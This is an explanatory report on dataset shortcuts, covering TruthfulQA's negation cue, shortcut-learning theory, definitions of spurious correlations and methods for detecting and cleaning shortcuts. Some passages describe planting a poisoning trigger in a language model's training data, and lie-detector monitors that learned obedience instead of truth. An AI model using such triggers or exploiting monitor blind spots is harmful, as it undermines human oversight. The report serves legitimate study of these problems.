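# Removing shortcuts from datasets automatically without creating new artefacts

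## What a dataset shortcut is and what cleaning is meant to do

A dataset shortcut is a cue that lets a model predict the right answers in a dataset without the ability that the dataset is meant to teach or test. Shortcuts turn up in both training and test data. Cleaning a dataset means changing it so that a shortcut stops predicting the answer.

Counting words exposes a shortcut in TruthfulQA, a widely used test of whether language models repeat common human falsehoods. Its current version has 790 questions, each with one true and one false answer, and the model must pick the true one. In *Judging by the Cover*, Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026) found "not" in 96 of the true answers and 38 of the false ones. The counts are 195 and 49 for "no", and 61 and zero for "nothing". They also trained a small classifier on six surface properties of the answers, such as length, hedging and the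 number of negations, without showing it the questions. On answers not used in training, it distinguished true answers from false ones 68.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

An item's label is the answer that the dataset records as correct, here "true" or "false". The core feature is the part of the input that makes the label correct. In TruthfulQA, this is what the answer asserts, taken together with the question. The surplus of negations is the shortcut. The small classifier is a probe, a model trained only to measure how well some part or property of the input predicts the label. It is specifically a partial-input probe, because it is given too little of the input to do the task properly.

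Researchers usually report a probe's success as an AUC, which is the chance that the probe ranks a randomly chosen true answer above a randomly chosen false one. Guessing gives 0.5, perfect separation gives 1, and a figure well below 0.5 means that the probe tends to rank false answers higher. The TruthfulQA probe reached 0.715, but only 0.592 without its negation features, so negation accounts for most of its advantage over guessing.

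In fairness to TruthfulQA, its questions are about misconceptions, and "no" is often the right response to one. Namjoo and colleagues grant this, but still hold that a general test of truthfulness should not reveal so much through its wording. The dispute is about what the test is for, so a definition of shortcuts has to account for a test's purpose. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (Steinmann, Divo and colleagues, 2024) starts from a task that maps input features to a target, and defines a subset of those features as relevant to solving the task in the intended way. Any correlation between the target and a feature outside that subset is spurious, however strong it is. In the paper's running example, a model must sort photographs into waterbirds and landbirds. Water in the background is spurious if the task is to recognise the bird, but relevant if the task is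 to recognise the habitat.

Some authors use "shortcut" to mean the rule that a model ends up following. People who clean data need a word for the cue itself, which is in the dataset whether or not any model has used it yet, so this report uses "shortcut" to mean the cue.

### Emergent and planted shortcuts

The negations in TruthfulQA are an emergent shortcut, meaning one that arose by accident when people collected, wrote or selected the data. In *Mask of Truth*, Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues (2025) looked for emergent shortcuts in PadChest, a collection of chest X-rays. They trained and tested models on several masked versions of the images, including one with a rectangle containing the lungs blacked out. For effusion, a build-up of fluid around the lungs, the AUC stayed between 0.85 and 0.93 across the versions. Part of this performance may be legitimate, because the fluid can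 sit just outside a lung mask. But models trained on whole images also did better with only the lungs removed than with only the lungs visible, which is hard to explain if they had learned to read lungs.

Some emergent shortcuts come from the world and others from how the data was sampled. Waterbirds spend more time near water than other birds do, so even a random sample of bird photographs would contain the background cue. A photographer's signature that appears only on the waterbird pictures is there because of who happened to supply them.

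A planted shortcut is one that someone added on purpose. Attackers plant shortcuts to poison training data, while researchers do it because a cue of known position and strength lets them check whether a method finds it. In *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025) inserted actors' names into film reviews so that one name (the "good" actor) always went with positive reviews and another (the "bad" actor) with negative ones, then trained GPT-2, a small language model, to classify the sentiment. With names planted in only 0.3% of the training reviews, accuracy on positive test reviews fell from 84% with the original name to 54% with the "bad" actor's name, and accuracy on negative reviews fell from 70% to 33% with the "good" actor's. At 1%, the model misclassified every review containing the name linked to the opposite sentiment.

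That 33% is a worst-group accuracy, meaning the accuracy on the subgroup where a model does worst. This is usually the subgroup where relying on a shortcut gives the wrong answer. The low accuracy would not have shown up in an average over ordinary reviews, because few of them mention the actor.

The same can be done with images. *Self-Supervision on Images and Text Reduces Reliance on Visual Shortcut Features* (2022) describes chest X-rays stamped with a different symbol for each of five labels. Nine in ten images received symbols, and nine in ten of those received the correct ones. One test set had the symbol only on images with the condition, and another had it only on images without the condition, so a model that relied on the symbols would do very well on the first and very badly on the second.

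### Why a trained model takes the easy cue

Training adjusts a model to reduce its error, which depends only on whether the model's output for each item matches the label. A model that counts negations and a model that uses the facts have the same error on every item where both are right, so training does not favour the core feature.

Neural networks tend to favour simple cues. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020), which grouped many separate failures under one name, calls this tendency the "principle of least effort", a phrase borrowed from linguistics. The paper also points out that the usual training objective encourages a network to stop learning once it has a simple predictor that works.

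*SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) proves that a small two-layer network can learn a shortcut first and then fail to learn the real rule. Each item in the data has many coordinates, each either +1 or −1. The label depends on whether the first two coordinates differ, so neither of them predicts anything alone. The third coordinate is the shortcut, and it agrees with the label on all but a small fraction of items. Under ordinary training the network picks up the third coordinate first, and the weight on it grows exponentially. Soon the network gets most items right by a wide margin, so little error remains to drive further learning and the real signal stays suppressed. The finished network is right on almost every item where the shortcut agrees with the label and wrong on almost every item where it does not. This happens with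 about as much data as would be enough to learn the real rule if the shortcut were absent.

The proof covers an extreme case, in which the share of disagreeing items shrinks towards zero as the number of coordinates grows. When that share stays fixed, preliminary evidence is slightly more encouraging, as the network seems to learn the real rule eventually, though it never loses the shortcut.

Would more data help? Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, give a way to think about it. They treat a learner as picking the rule that gives the shortest total description of the labels. A rule p costs L(p) bits to write down, plus D(p) extra bits for each item that it predicts imperfectly, so with N items the learner minimises

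L(p) + N × D(p).

A shortcut is cheap to write down and a little inaccurate. The core rule costs more and predicts better. Setting the two totals equal shows that the core rule wins once

N > (L(core) − L(shortcut)) / (D(shortcut) − D(core)).

If the core rule takes 10,000 more bits to write down than the shortcut and saves a tenth of a bit per item, the learner switches to it at 100,000 items. If the shortcut predicts the labels just as well as the core rule, the denominator is zero and the learner won't switch, however much data it gets from the same source. In this theory, cleaning makes the shortcut less accurate, which raises D(shortcut) and reduces the amount of data needed for the switch. In experiments on handwritten digits with added colours and watermarks, Marty and colleagues found that neural networks moved between cues in the order the theory predicts. With enough data, a learner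 may also switch from the core rule to a complicated cue that is specific to the source and predicts slightly better.

Testing may not reveal a shortcut, because researchers usually split one dataset at random into training and test sets, and a cue found throughout the dataset will appear in both. Geirhos and colleagues demonstrate this with a toy task of telling stars from moons. In the training images, the stars are always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons are in the other two corners. A simple network does very well on new images with the same layout but does no better than guessing when the shapes move, because it learned location instead of shape.

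Shortcuts also occur in medical imaging. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, tested pneumonia detection on 158,323 chest radiographs from three institutions. According to Geirhos and colleagues, the model could identify almost perfectly which hospital system a scan came from, for example by a metal token in the image, and combined this with how common pneumonia was there. It did much worse on scans from new hospitals. *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* reports that models lost half their predictive performance when tested on images from another hospital system instead of held-out images from the original source.

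### Cleaning, and the two ways it fails

There are five main ways to clean:

- Deletion drops the items on which the shortcut works best.
- Reweighting keeps every item but makes some of them count for more.
- Addition brings in new items on which the shortcut points the wrong way.
- Rewriting changes the wording of a text so that the cue no longer goes with the label.
- Image editing does the same to pixels, for example by painting out a hospital's marker.

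Deletion leaves only original items, whose labels somebody has already checked. Its effect is also easy to judge against a random-removal control, which deletes the same number of items at random to show how much the choice of items mattered. Rewriting and image editing aim to make counterfactual edits, small changes that alter one chosen feature and leave the rest alone. A validator, which can be a model or a person, accepts or rejects each automatic edit, but it can be wrong about whether the edit changed only that feature.

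Cleaning can fail by leaving behind a shortcut that was already in the data, called a residual shortcut. When Namjoo and colleagues ran an existing filter called AFLite on TruthfulQA, their surface probe still reached an AUC of 0.603 on the 476 remaining pairs, compared with 0.715 after random removal. The filter had weakened the shortcut but left a good part of it in place. A procedure's coverage is the set of shortcuts in the data that it acts on, and any shortcut outside that set is likely to survive.

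Cleaning can also fail by creating a new cue that predicts the label, called a cleaning artefact. Suppose someone asks a language model to rewrite TruthfulQA's false answers with more negations and leaves the true ones unchanged. The negation counts now match, but only the false answers have passed through a language model, so any trace of the model's style predicts the label. A small change can have the same effect in images. In photographs of the eye, Sourget and colleagues masked everything except the optic disc, where the signs of glaucoma appear, and then enlarged the visible area slightly for one class only. The AUC rose to 1.0 at the smallest enlargement they tried. This was a deliberate test, but an automatic masking tool that behaved a little differently on diseased eyes would have a similar effect. Even deleting items, which adds no new content, can change which of the remaining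 items are predictable.

A residual shortcut and a cleaning artefact can produce the same probe result on the cleaned data, since the result shows only that something still predicts the label. Running the same probe on the original data helps to separate them. A cue that already predicted the label there is residual, and the remedy is to widen the coverage of the cleaning. A cue that appears only after cleaning is a suspected artefact, and wider coverage by the same method may make it worse. In that case the edit itself has to change, perhaps by applying it to both classes.

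### Who needs clean data

Benchmark builders need to remove shortcuts because a score is supposed to measure an ability. Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*, examined VSI-Bench, a set of questions about the layout of scenes in videos. More than half of its counting questions have the answer "2". They trained a video model on 10,000 further questions made from the same templates, and its score rose by 20.4 points. Without the video, the same training raised the score by 18.8 points. The 20.4-point gain, seen alone, could therefore be mistaken for a large advance in spatial reasoning.

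For people who train classifiers, the harm appears later, when the classifier is used at the new hospital. People who train language models have a version of both problems. A reward model scores answers to steer the training of another model, and it learns from pairs of answers in which somebody has marked the better one. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) collects evidence that longer and more flattering answers are over-represented among the preferred ones, and that training against a reward model that learns from these pairs can greatly amplify a slight initial skew towards length. *Selective Tie Learning* (2026) notes that reward models often favour longer answers that are no more helpful.

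Shortcuts matter even more in monitors, which are meant to catch a model misbehaving. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) tested detectors that read a language model's internal activity and judge whether its output is true. In one test, the correct answer broke a formatting instruction and the wrong answer obeyed it. Nearly all the earlier detectors tended to rank the wrong answer as more truthful, most of them with an AUC under 0.2. They had apparently learned to detect obedience, which goes with truth in their training data. The researchers then trained a new detector on data that included cases where the instruction demanded a false answer, and it scored an AUC of 1.0 on that test. Because they had built the data to defeat this confusion, the perfect score is weaker evidence than the detector's AUC of 0.976 on a separate set, where the model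 played characters such as a flat-earther. The researchers still expect that many more spurious cues remain to be found.

Datasets of this kind contain thousands or millions of items, too many for people to read in search of stray negations. This raises the questions of how much of the cleaning a program can do, from choosing the cues to checking the edits, and whether anyone can tell afterwards that it worked. A probe can show that a shortcut exists, but if it finds nothing, it rules out only the cues it could detect. Namjoo and colleagues acknowledge this limit for their own cleaned version of TruthfulQA.

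## Deciding which cues are spurious

A program that cleans a dataset cannot identify spurious cues just by how well they predict the label, because core features predict it too. *FiLoRA* (2026) measured how much information different groups of features carry about the label. In RAVDESS, a collection of recordings of actors expressing emotions, irrelevant surface features of the picture were about as informative as the actors' expressions. In MM-IMDb, where the task is to name a film's genre, conspicuous details of appearance and setting were more informative than several features that were mostly core.

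Statistics has a stricter definition, under which a correlation is spurious if neither variable causes the other, but this doesn't settle the matter either. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, give the example of tides and moonlight. The phase of the moon affects both, so their correlation is spurious, yet a model could predict tides fairly well from the brightness of the night.

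Bell and Wang analysed 65 machine-learning papers on spurious correlations and found that very few relied on a causal definition. Researchers instead asked whether a correlation was relevant to the task, whether it held on new data, whether a person would use it, and whether it did harm. The metal token in the pneumonia X-rays fails on all four counts, but the criteria can conflict. A texture that indicates disease in every hospital but that no radiologist can see would hold on new data, yet a person would not use it. Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021) make judgement part of the definition in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, where a spurious correlation is a model's dependence on something that "an analyst thinks shouldn't matter".

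### Three definitions and three words

Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022), in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, found three definitions of a spurious cue in use in language research. The definitions differ on the words "cat", "not" and "amazing". Natural language inference is the task of deciding whether a second sentence follows from a first, contradicts it, or does neither. In SNLI, a large dataset for this task, "cat" and "not" are both more common in contradictions. "Amazing" is associated with positive film reviews.

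| A correlation is spurious if it... | "cat" | "not" | "amazing" |
|---|---|---|---|
| exists for no apparent reason | spurious | disputed | genuine |
| does not hold in general | spurious | depends on the threshold | depends on the threshold |
| links any single word to a label | spurious | spurious | spurious |

The word "cat" is clearly a spurious cue for contradiction in SNLI, because nothing about cats makes one sentence contradict another. It is harder to decide whether "not" is spurious. Denying a sentence is a natural way to contradict it, but the crowd workers who wrote SNLI's second sentences also tended to insert a negation whenever they needed a contradiction. The correlation between "not" and contradiction is therefore partly legitimate and partly an artefact, and the data doesn't show how much of it is an artefact.

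Asking whether a correlation holds in general replaces that argument with one about how often a cue may fail before it counts as spurious. "Amazing" usually signals praise, for example, but it doesn't in "not amazing" or in a sarcastic review. Under the third definition, every word that predicts a label is spurious, so no one has to set a threshold.

### The competency assumption

That third definition comes from Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*. They assume that in a language-understanding task no single feature should carry any information about the label. For every feature x and every label y,

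p(y | x) = 1 / (number of labels).

If we assume that each label is equally likely given any single word, then with two labels, half of the reviews that contain "amazing" would have to be negative. This assumption also gives a simple statistical test for suspect words.

Gardner and colleagues reason that understanding language means combining pieces that mean little on their own. A competent reader knows that "amazing" can appear under a negation or in a joke, so they don't judge a review by that word alone. A model that does has learned how often reviewers use a word, not how sentences express opinions. Gardner and colleagues accept that the word is useful to anyone who only wants to classify reviews, but they object to it in data meant to test understanding.

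They also explain why real datasets break the rule. Suppose people draw items from a perfectly balanced source but discard a negative item containing "amazing" with probability r. Of the kept items that contain the word, a share of 1/(2 − r) are positive, which is two-thirds when r is one half. Collecting more items from the same people does not change that share.

The rule is hard to apply without exceptions, and Gardner and colleagues make one themselves. They also study whether a prepositional phrase belongs to the verb, as in "ate spaghetti with forks", or to the noun, as in "ate spaghetti with meatballs". They treat each pair of verb and preposition as a feature. After "have", a phrase beginning with "of" almost always belongs to the noun, so this pair predicts the label nearly perfectly. They do not count it as an artefact, because English grammar almost entirely determines the answer.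 They could not have made that judgement from the statistics alone. They also concede that choosing what counts as a simple feature is somewhat arbitrary.

Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, works out what the assumption requires. In his toy language, every review has a subject, a linking verb and an adjective, as in "the pizza was delicious". If reviewers like pizza more than sushi, "pizza" predicts a positive label even though swapping the foods would not change any review's sentiment. A cleaning method should remove this correlation, and can do so by balancing the data so that reviews praise both foods equally often. Making the other words uninformative too would take a much stranger dataset, in which half of the positive reviews praise by negation ("wasn't disappointing") and half of the negative ones complain by negation ("wasn't great"). In that dataset, "n't" would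 not predict the label, but deleting it from a review would still reverse the meaning. Whether a word predicts the label therefore doesn't show whether it affects the label.

### Balancing too little and too much

Schwartz and Stanovsky accept the argument about single words and extend it to phrases. If "amazing" is suspect because context can reverse its meaning, so is every phrase whose meaning context can reverse. Their first toy dataset has four reviews. "Very good" and "not bad" are positive, while "very bad" and "not good" are negative. Each of the four words appears once with each label, so the data meets the competency assumption.

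A model can still classify all four reviews correctly by memorising word pairs. Given the new review "not very good", it matches "very good" and wrongly predicts "positive". Given "good" alone, it has no pair to match, so its prediction is a guess. Balancing single words leaves this shortcut in place, and removing it would require balancing word pairs too.

The second toy dataset shows what happens then. Its labels follow the XOR function, which is 1 when two inputs differ and 0 when they match. Neither input predicts anything by itself. To balance the pairs, someone adds a copy of each item with the opposite label:

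| First input | Second input | Original label | Label of the added copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Every input now appears equally often with both labels, so no model can learn anything from the data. The same happens with real text if we balance every combination of up to n words, where n is the length of the longest document.

The two toy datasets are the same problem. Coding "very" as 0 and "not" as 1, "bad" as 0 and "good" as 1, and a positive label as 1 turns the four reviews into the XOR table. The pair "very good" is a shortcut in the reviews, but an XOR learner is supposed to use the corresponding pair of inputs. The difference is that readers of the reviews know English and expect what a model learns to extend to "not very good", and that expectation isn't in the four rows.

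Schwartz and Stanovsky leave open whether some middle degree of balancing removes every spurious correlation while keeping enough signal to learn from, and whether an algorithm could find it. Balancing all combinations would remove all signal. No one does this in practice, but Schwartz and Stanovsky argue that filtering with ever stronger models moves datasets towards that limit.

Schwartz and Stanovsky also doubt that a middle ground in balancing would be worth finding, because some default associations are useful. Asked in 2022 who the president of the United States was, a person would have said Joe Biden, although the right answer changes if the conversation is about 2019 or a television series. People are usually happy to receive a gift, and elephants are usually taller than zebras. Context usually leaves things out, and a dataset balanced until such associations predicted nothing would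 teach a model to have no expectations about what is missing. Schwartz and Stanovsky make an exception for social stereotypes, which they think models should be discouraged from using as defaults.

Defaults can also mislead. In one of their examples, a sentiment classifier labelled the sentence "To my great surprise, the movie turned out different than what I thought" positive with 99.99% confidence, apparently because of "great" and "surprise", though the sentence doesn't reveal whether the writer was pleased. They would prefer a model that declines to answer in such cases. They concede that balancing removes some spurious correlations and can improve performance on new data. They argue against hoping to remove all of them, so whoever cleans the dataset still has to choose which ones to remove.

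### Cues that are irrelevant and cues that are necessary

One way to make that choice is to ask what would happen to the correct label if the cue changed. Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, use two quantities from the theory of causation:

- The probability of necessity is the chance that the label would change if the feature were replaced by something else that fits the context.
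- The probability of sufficiency is the chance that putting the feature into an item that lacks it, and has a different label, would produce the label in question.

Under one definition, a feature is spurious to the extent that it is not sufficient for the label. In "Spielberg's new film is brilliant", the director's name is neither necessary nor sufficient for a positive label, so a model should ignore it. The word "not" can be necessary without being sufficient. If one sentence states that a sum of money grows over time and a second states that it "will not grow", removing "not" removes the contradiction. But "not" isn't sufficient for a contradiction, since plenty of sentences containing it contradict nothing.

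The distinction matters for cleaning because the same treatment affects the two kinds of cue differently. Joshi and colleagues trained a language model on a natural language inference dataset containing one cue of each kind. The irrelevant cue was a pair of exclamation marks, which they planted mostly in examples with the neutral label. The necessary cue was word overlap, where most words of the second sentence also appear in the first. They balanced the labels for each cue, then trained on sentence pairs with the cue and tested on pairs without it, and vice versa. The exclamation marks made little difference. But a model trained on high-overlap pairs did badly on low-overlap pairs, even though overlap didn't predict the label in its training data, because low-overlap pairs require other knowledge, such as that northern Canada is cold.

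They also tried erasing each cue from the model's internal representations. Erasing overlap greatly reduced accuracy on the task, while erasing the exclamation marks did not. This experiment altered a model rather than a dataset, but it suggests that completely removing a necessary cue would also remove part of the task.

A program can't decide on its own which cues are spurious. A language model can propose replacement words, but a person still has to read the altered items and say what their labels should be. Whether a cue is spurious also varies from item to item. A film's title is normally irrelevant to sentiment, but it matters in "This movie was on a similar level as Titanic".

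### Two causal stories for one dataset

Spurious cues are hard to identify even when the term is defined exactly. In *ZIN*, Lin, Tan and colleagues (2022) call a feature invariant if it directly causes the label, because that relationship stays the same when other conditions change. They call every other feature that predicts the label spurious. They prove that a learner cannot identify the invariant features from inputs and labels alone.

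Their example uses images of handwritten digits, each a 0 or a 1 and each red or green. The label is also 0 or 1. The data mixes equal amounts from two sources, with no record of which image came from which:

| What matches the label | Share of images |
|---|---|
| Both shape and colour | 63.75% |
| Shape only | 11.25% |
| Colour only | 21.25% |
| Neither | 3.75% |

In one explanation of these numbers, shape causes the label and matches it in 75% of images. The label then influences colour, which matches it in 80% of images from one source and 90% from the other, an average of 85%. In another explanation, colour causes the label and matches it in 85% of images. The label then influences shape, which matches it in 80% of images from one source and 70% from the other, an average of 75%. Under both explanations, both features match the label in 0.75 × 0.85 = 63.75% of images, and the other three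 rows are also the same. The explanations differ only in which feature will still work at a third source.

Lin and colleagues built both datasets and tested several methods on new images in which the unstable feature matched the label only 10% of the time.

| Method | Told which source each image came from? | Test accuracy when shape is the cause | Test accuracy when colour is the cause |
|---|---|---|---|
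| Ordinary training | No | 14.5% | 80.1% |
| LfF | No | 21.2% | 74.2% |
| EIIL | No | 67.2% | 17.8% |
| IRM | Yes | 66.4% | 84.7% |

EIIL is designed to work without source records. It trains an ordinary model, assumes that the model has mostly learned the shortcut, and uses it to guess how the data divide into sources. Here, an ordinary model relies on colour because colour is the better predictor, so EIIL avoids colour in both datasets. This works in one but fails badly in the other. IRM, which looks for features that relate to the label in the same way at every source, succeeds on both because it uses the source records. LfF, which gives more weight to the items that a biased model gets wrong, depends on colour in both.

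Their theorem extends this to any pooled data in which spurious features are associated with the label. Some other process, with at least part of those features among the label's causes, could have produced the same data. *Peel, Don't Whack* (Alavi, 2026) calculates the consequence for one core feature and one shortcut. On items where the two features disagree, a classifier's accuracies under the two processes must add up to 100%, because the inputs are the same and the correct labels are swapped, so a classifier that gets 95% of these items right under one process gets 5% right under the other.

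Automatic methods can still be useful. Networks often learn shortcuts first, so a method built on that assumption will often be right. But the assumption comes from outside the dataset, and more data of the same kind cannot test it. An attacker can exploit this by planting a cue that looks like a natural feature.

### What breaks the tie

Lin and colleagues note that dates, map coordinates and other information about where each item came from often come with the data. The shortcut also has to behave differently across sources. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that, in a simplified linear model, the core feature can be impossible to identify even with unlimited data if the shortcut behaves identically at every source. Otherwise, under certain conditions, the amount of data needed falls with the square of the difference between sources,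 so doubling the difference cuts the requirement to a quarter. A few very different hospitals can therefore be more useful than many similar ones. Each shortcut has to vary somewhere, because variation in one doesn't expose another that stays constant.

Computing time may also be a limit. Zhou and colleagues construct cases in which an exhaustive search would find the core feature from a manageable amount of data but no fast algorithm would. They assume that a related search problem is hard. Their result concerns the worst case, so it doesn't show that ordinary datasets are intractable.

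Group labels give more direct information. For each item, they record both the class and whether the shortcut is present, for example "waterbird on land". Someone must identify a shortcut before anyone can label it, so group labels help remove known cues but do little to reveal unknown ones. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) notes that group labels are rarely available and that labelling by hand quickly becomes infeasible for larger datasets. The study also tested labels produced by SpRAy, a tool that clusters explanations of a model's decisions. On the harder datasets, these labels were considerably less accurate, and correction methods usually worked less well with them than with the true labels.

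An intervention is a counterfactual edit to the suspected cue. If the correct label stays the same after the edit, it did not depend on that cue. Generative models can now produce many such edits, but Alavi points out that any collection of edits covers only some of the shortcuts, and that validators make mistakes. A validator also needs to know the core feature, which depends on the task.

All of these methods therefore involve human judgement, which people can also apply directly by writing rules. A rule such as "the actors' names should not affect the sentiment of a film review", which is close to one of Eisenstein's examples, takes one sentence to write and applies to every item in the dataset. However, someone must know the subject well enough to write the rule, and informed people may disagree about it. Eisenstein concludes that no one can meaningfully define a spurious correlation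 without such knowledge.

A language model can supply some of that knowledge. In one version of Alavi's method, a model compares descriptions of images that are difficult for a classifier with descriptions of easy ones, and turns the differences into hypotheses about context. A language-model filter then drops any hypothesis about the object itself. This is consistent with the impossibility proof, because the language model adds knowledge that was not in the dataset. It can still be wrong about the purpose of the data. If the task were to recognise habitats, a filter that treated the bird as the object would drop hypotheses about the bird, even though the bird would then be the spurious cue.

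### Negation in TruthfulQA

Negation in TruthfulQA is a difficult case. Lin, Hilton and Evans wrote its questions to target misconceptions, so the right answer is often a denial. For example, the truthful answer to what happens to people who break a mirror is that nothing in particular does. According to Namjoo and colleagues, 25% of the true answers open with a negation, compared with 6% of the false ones. This imbalance exists even though Lin, Chua and Evans (2025), in *New, improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA*, chose the false answers by hand to match the true ones in format and length where possible.

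Whether negation is spurious depends on the definition. Its correlation with the label has an obvious reason, so it is not spurious in the sense that "cat" is. Under the competency assumption it is spurious, like any other predictive word. It is also necessary in Joshi and colleagues' sense, since removing the "no" from a true answer would often make it false. Eisenstein adds that neither statistical balance nor the effect of changing a word singles out negation for removal, because both would apply equally to the words being negated.

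Whether the cue holds in general can partly be tested. Namjoo and colleagues had a language model write 131 ordinary factual questions, each with a true and a false answer, without asking for any particular style. Their six-feature classifier, trained on all of TruthfulQA, picked the true answer in 59.5% of these pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. It was wrong on all of another 131 pairs, written so that the false answers had the negations, hedges and extra length. The cues seem to have some predictive value outside TruthfulQA, but the test is small and combines all six features, so it is weak evidence about negation alone.

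Treating negation as a shortcut can leave a dataset with few questions on topics where the correct answer is often negative. Namjoo and colleagues cleaned TruthfulQA by deleting the pairs that most reinforced the surface differences, and kept 476 of 790. They describe the deletions as broad, and all 37 categories keep at least one pair, but the losses are uneven. The cleaned version retains 14 of 16 questions about misquotations and 12 of 13 about advertising, but only 6 of 22 about superstitions and 6 of 21 about myths and fairytales, where "nothing happens" is often the correct reply. Adding questions to which "no" is the wrong answer, instead of deleting pairs, would keep all 22 superstition questions and still stop a preference for negation from raising a model's score, but someone would have to write and check the new questions.

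## Finding shortcuts in a dataset

Once someone suspected negation in TruthfulQA, checking it was easy, because a program can count "no" and "not" in seconds. Cues that nobody suspects are harder to find. Researchers mainly look for them by counting single words, training probes on part of the input, asking a language model to propose patterns, or comparing the labels with recorded facts about each item, such as its source. The effort required rises roughly in that order. Counting takes almost no computing, while recording facts about thousands of items can take months of human work if nobody did it when collecting the data.

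### Counting words

Gardner and colleagues base their test for suspicious words on the model of biased collection described earlier, in which a collector discards negative reviews containing "amazing" with probability r. Out of 200 reviews with the word, half of them positive, the collector keeps all 100 positive ones and 100 × (1 − r) negative ones, so the share of positive reviews among those kept is

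p(positive | "amazing") = 100 / (100 + 100 × (1 − r)) = 1 / (2 − r).

The share is one half when r is 0 and rises to 1 as r approaches 1. Gardner and colleagues use rejection as a simple stand-in for many real data-collection habits with the same result, such as crowd workers borrowing phrases from their instructions.

The test asks whether the observed share is too high for r to be zero. If a word occurs n times and a proportion p̂ of those occurrences come with a given label, the test statistic is

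z = (p̂ − p₀) / √(p₀(1 − p₀) / n),

where p₀ is the proportion expected without bias: one half with two labels, or one third with the three labels of SNLI. The statistic measures how far the observed proportion lies above the expected one, in units of the variation that chance alone would produce.

SNLI has a vocabulary of about 28,000 words, so a test with a 1% false-alarm rate would flag about 280 of them by chance, even in unbiased data. Gardner and colleagues therefore apply a Bonferroni correction, which divides the 1% by the number of words tested. This raises the z-score needed to flag a word from about 2.3 to about 5. A word that occurs 100 times is then flagged only if at least about 57% of its occurrences have the same label, while a word that occurs 10,000 times needs only about 36%.

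Earlier studies ranked words by how strongly they were associated with a label, using an arbitrary cutoff to exclude rare words. That method finds extreme cases such as "nobody" in contradictions. The z-test flagged many more words in SNLI, including ordinary ones that someone reading the data would be unlikely to suspect. The strongest evidence for the neutral label came from "for" and "to", and the strongest for entailment (where the second sentence follows from the first) came from "there".

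Trained models had also learned the associations. Gardner and colleagues gave single-word inputs to a language model trained on SNLI. On average, the probability it assigned to entailment was 14.7 percentage points higher for words with a high z for that label than for words with a low z. The difference was 12.5 points for contradiction and 7.9 for neutral. On RTE, a smaller dataset for the same task, it was only 2.2 points for entailment. One-word inputs are very unlike real ones, so these figures show that the model had learned the associations, but not how often they determine its answer to a full sentence pair.

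The z-test measures the strength of the evidence that a word is a cue, not how strong the cue is. A common word that goes with one label 36% of the time passes the test but is almost useless for guessing labels. With enough data, the test will flag any departure from one third, however small, so whoever cleans the dataset also needs to check the size of each departure.

The test also covers only the features on its list. It would find nothing in the earlier toy dataset of four two-word reviews, where only word pairs predict the label. Adding pairs helps only up to a point, because a vocabulary of 28,000 words has hundreds of millions of possible pairs. The correction therefore becomes much stricter, while each pair occurs less often than its words. The test would still miss length, word order and overlap between two sentences unless someone added them to the list.

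### Training a probe on part of the input

A partial-input probe can learn combinations that nobody listed. The best-known example comes from natural language inference, where the task is to classify how one sentence, the premise, relates to a second, the hypothesis. A model that receives only the hypothesis should do no better than guessing, which gives about a third accuracy on SNLI. In 2018, Gururangan and colleagues trained hypothesis-only models on that dataset and reached about 67%, according to Namjoo and colleagues. Poliak and colleagues extended the finding to ten inference datasets in the same year.

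Namjoo and colleagues also applied the six-feature probe from their TruthfulQA study to 13 other benchmarks. Its AUC was 0.591 on SNLI and 0.641 on MultiNLI, a successor to SNLI that covers more kinds of text. It was 0.525 on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, and 0.509, close to guessing, on PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning. They relied on AUC because accuracy can mislead when one label is much more common than the others. On SelfCheckGPT and OpenBookQA, for example, the probe was highly accurate, but always choosing the most common label would have done about as well.

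The six features let a person see which one gives the answers away, but they don't cover every possible shortcut. On SNLI the probe was less accurate than a hypothesis-only model, which can also use the vocabulary. The PIQA result therefore shows only that negation, hedging, length and the other listed features reveal little about the answers in that dataset.

For questions about images or videos, the usual check is a "blind" test, in which a model answers without seeing them. This measures what the model can already answer, but not what it could learn from regularities in the benchmark. Brown and colleagues' Test-set Stress-Test measures what a model could learn by training it on the test questions themselves. They randomly divide the questions into five parts, fine-tune Qwen2-7B, an openly available language model, on the text and correct answers of four parts, and have it answer the fifth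 from text alone. They do this five times, holding out a different part each time, so that the model answering each question has not trained on it.

Each question x gets a score s(x). For a multiple-choice question, s(x) is the probability the model assigns to the correct option. For a numerical question, it measures how close the model's answer is to the correct number. The benchmark's score is the average of s(x) over all questions.

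A model may get a high s(x) because it learned a pattern from the other questions or because it knew the answer before fine-tuning. To separate these causes, Brown and colleagues subtract the zero-shot score, which is the same model's score without fine-tuning. If the model gave the correct option a probability of 0.3 before fine-tuning and 0.8 after, the test's own patterns account for the difference of 0.5.

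| Benchmark | Zero-shot score | Score after training on the other folds | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| VSI-Bench | 24.7 | 42.7 | +17.9 |
| CV-Bench | 47.3 | 60.3 | +13.1 |
| MMStar | 24.2 | 29.5 | +5.4 |
| VideoMME | 29.2 | 33.4 | +4.1 |
| MMMU | 34.2 | 33.6 | −0.7 |

(The changes come from unrounded scores.)

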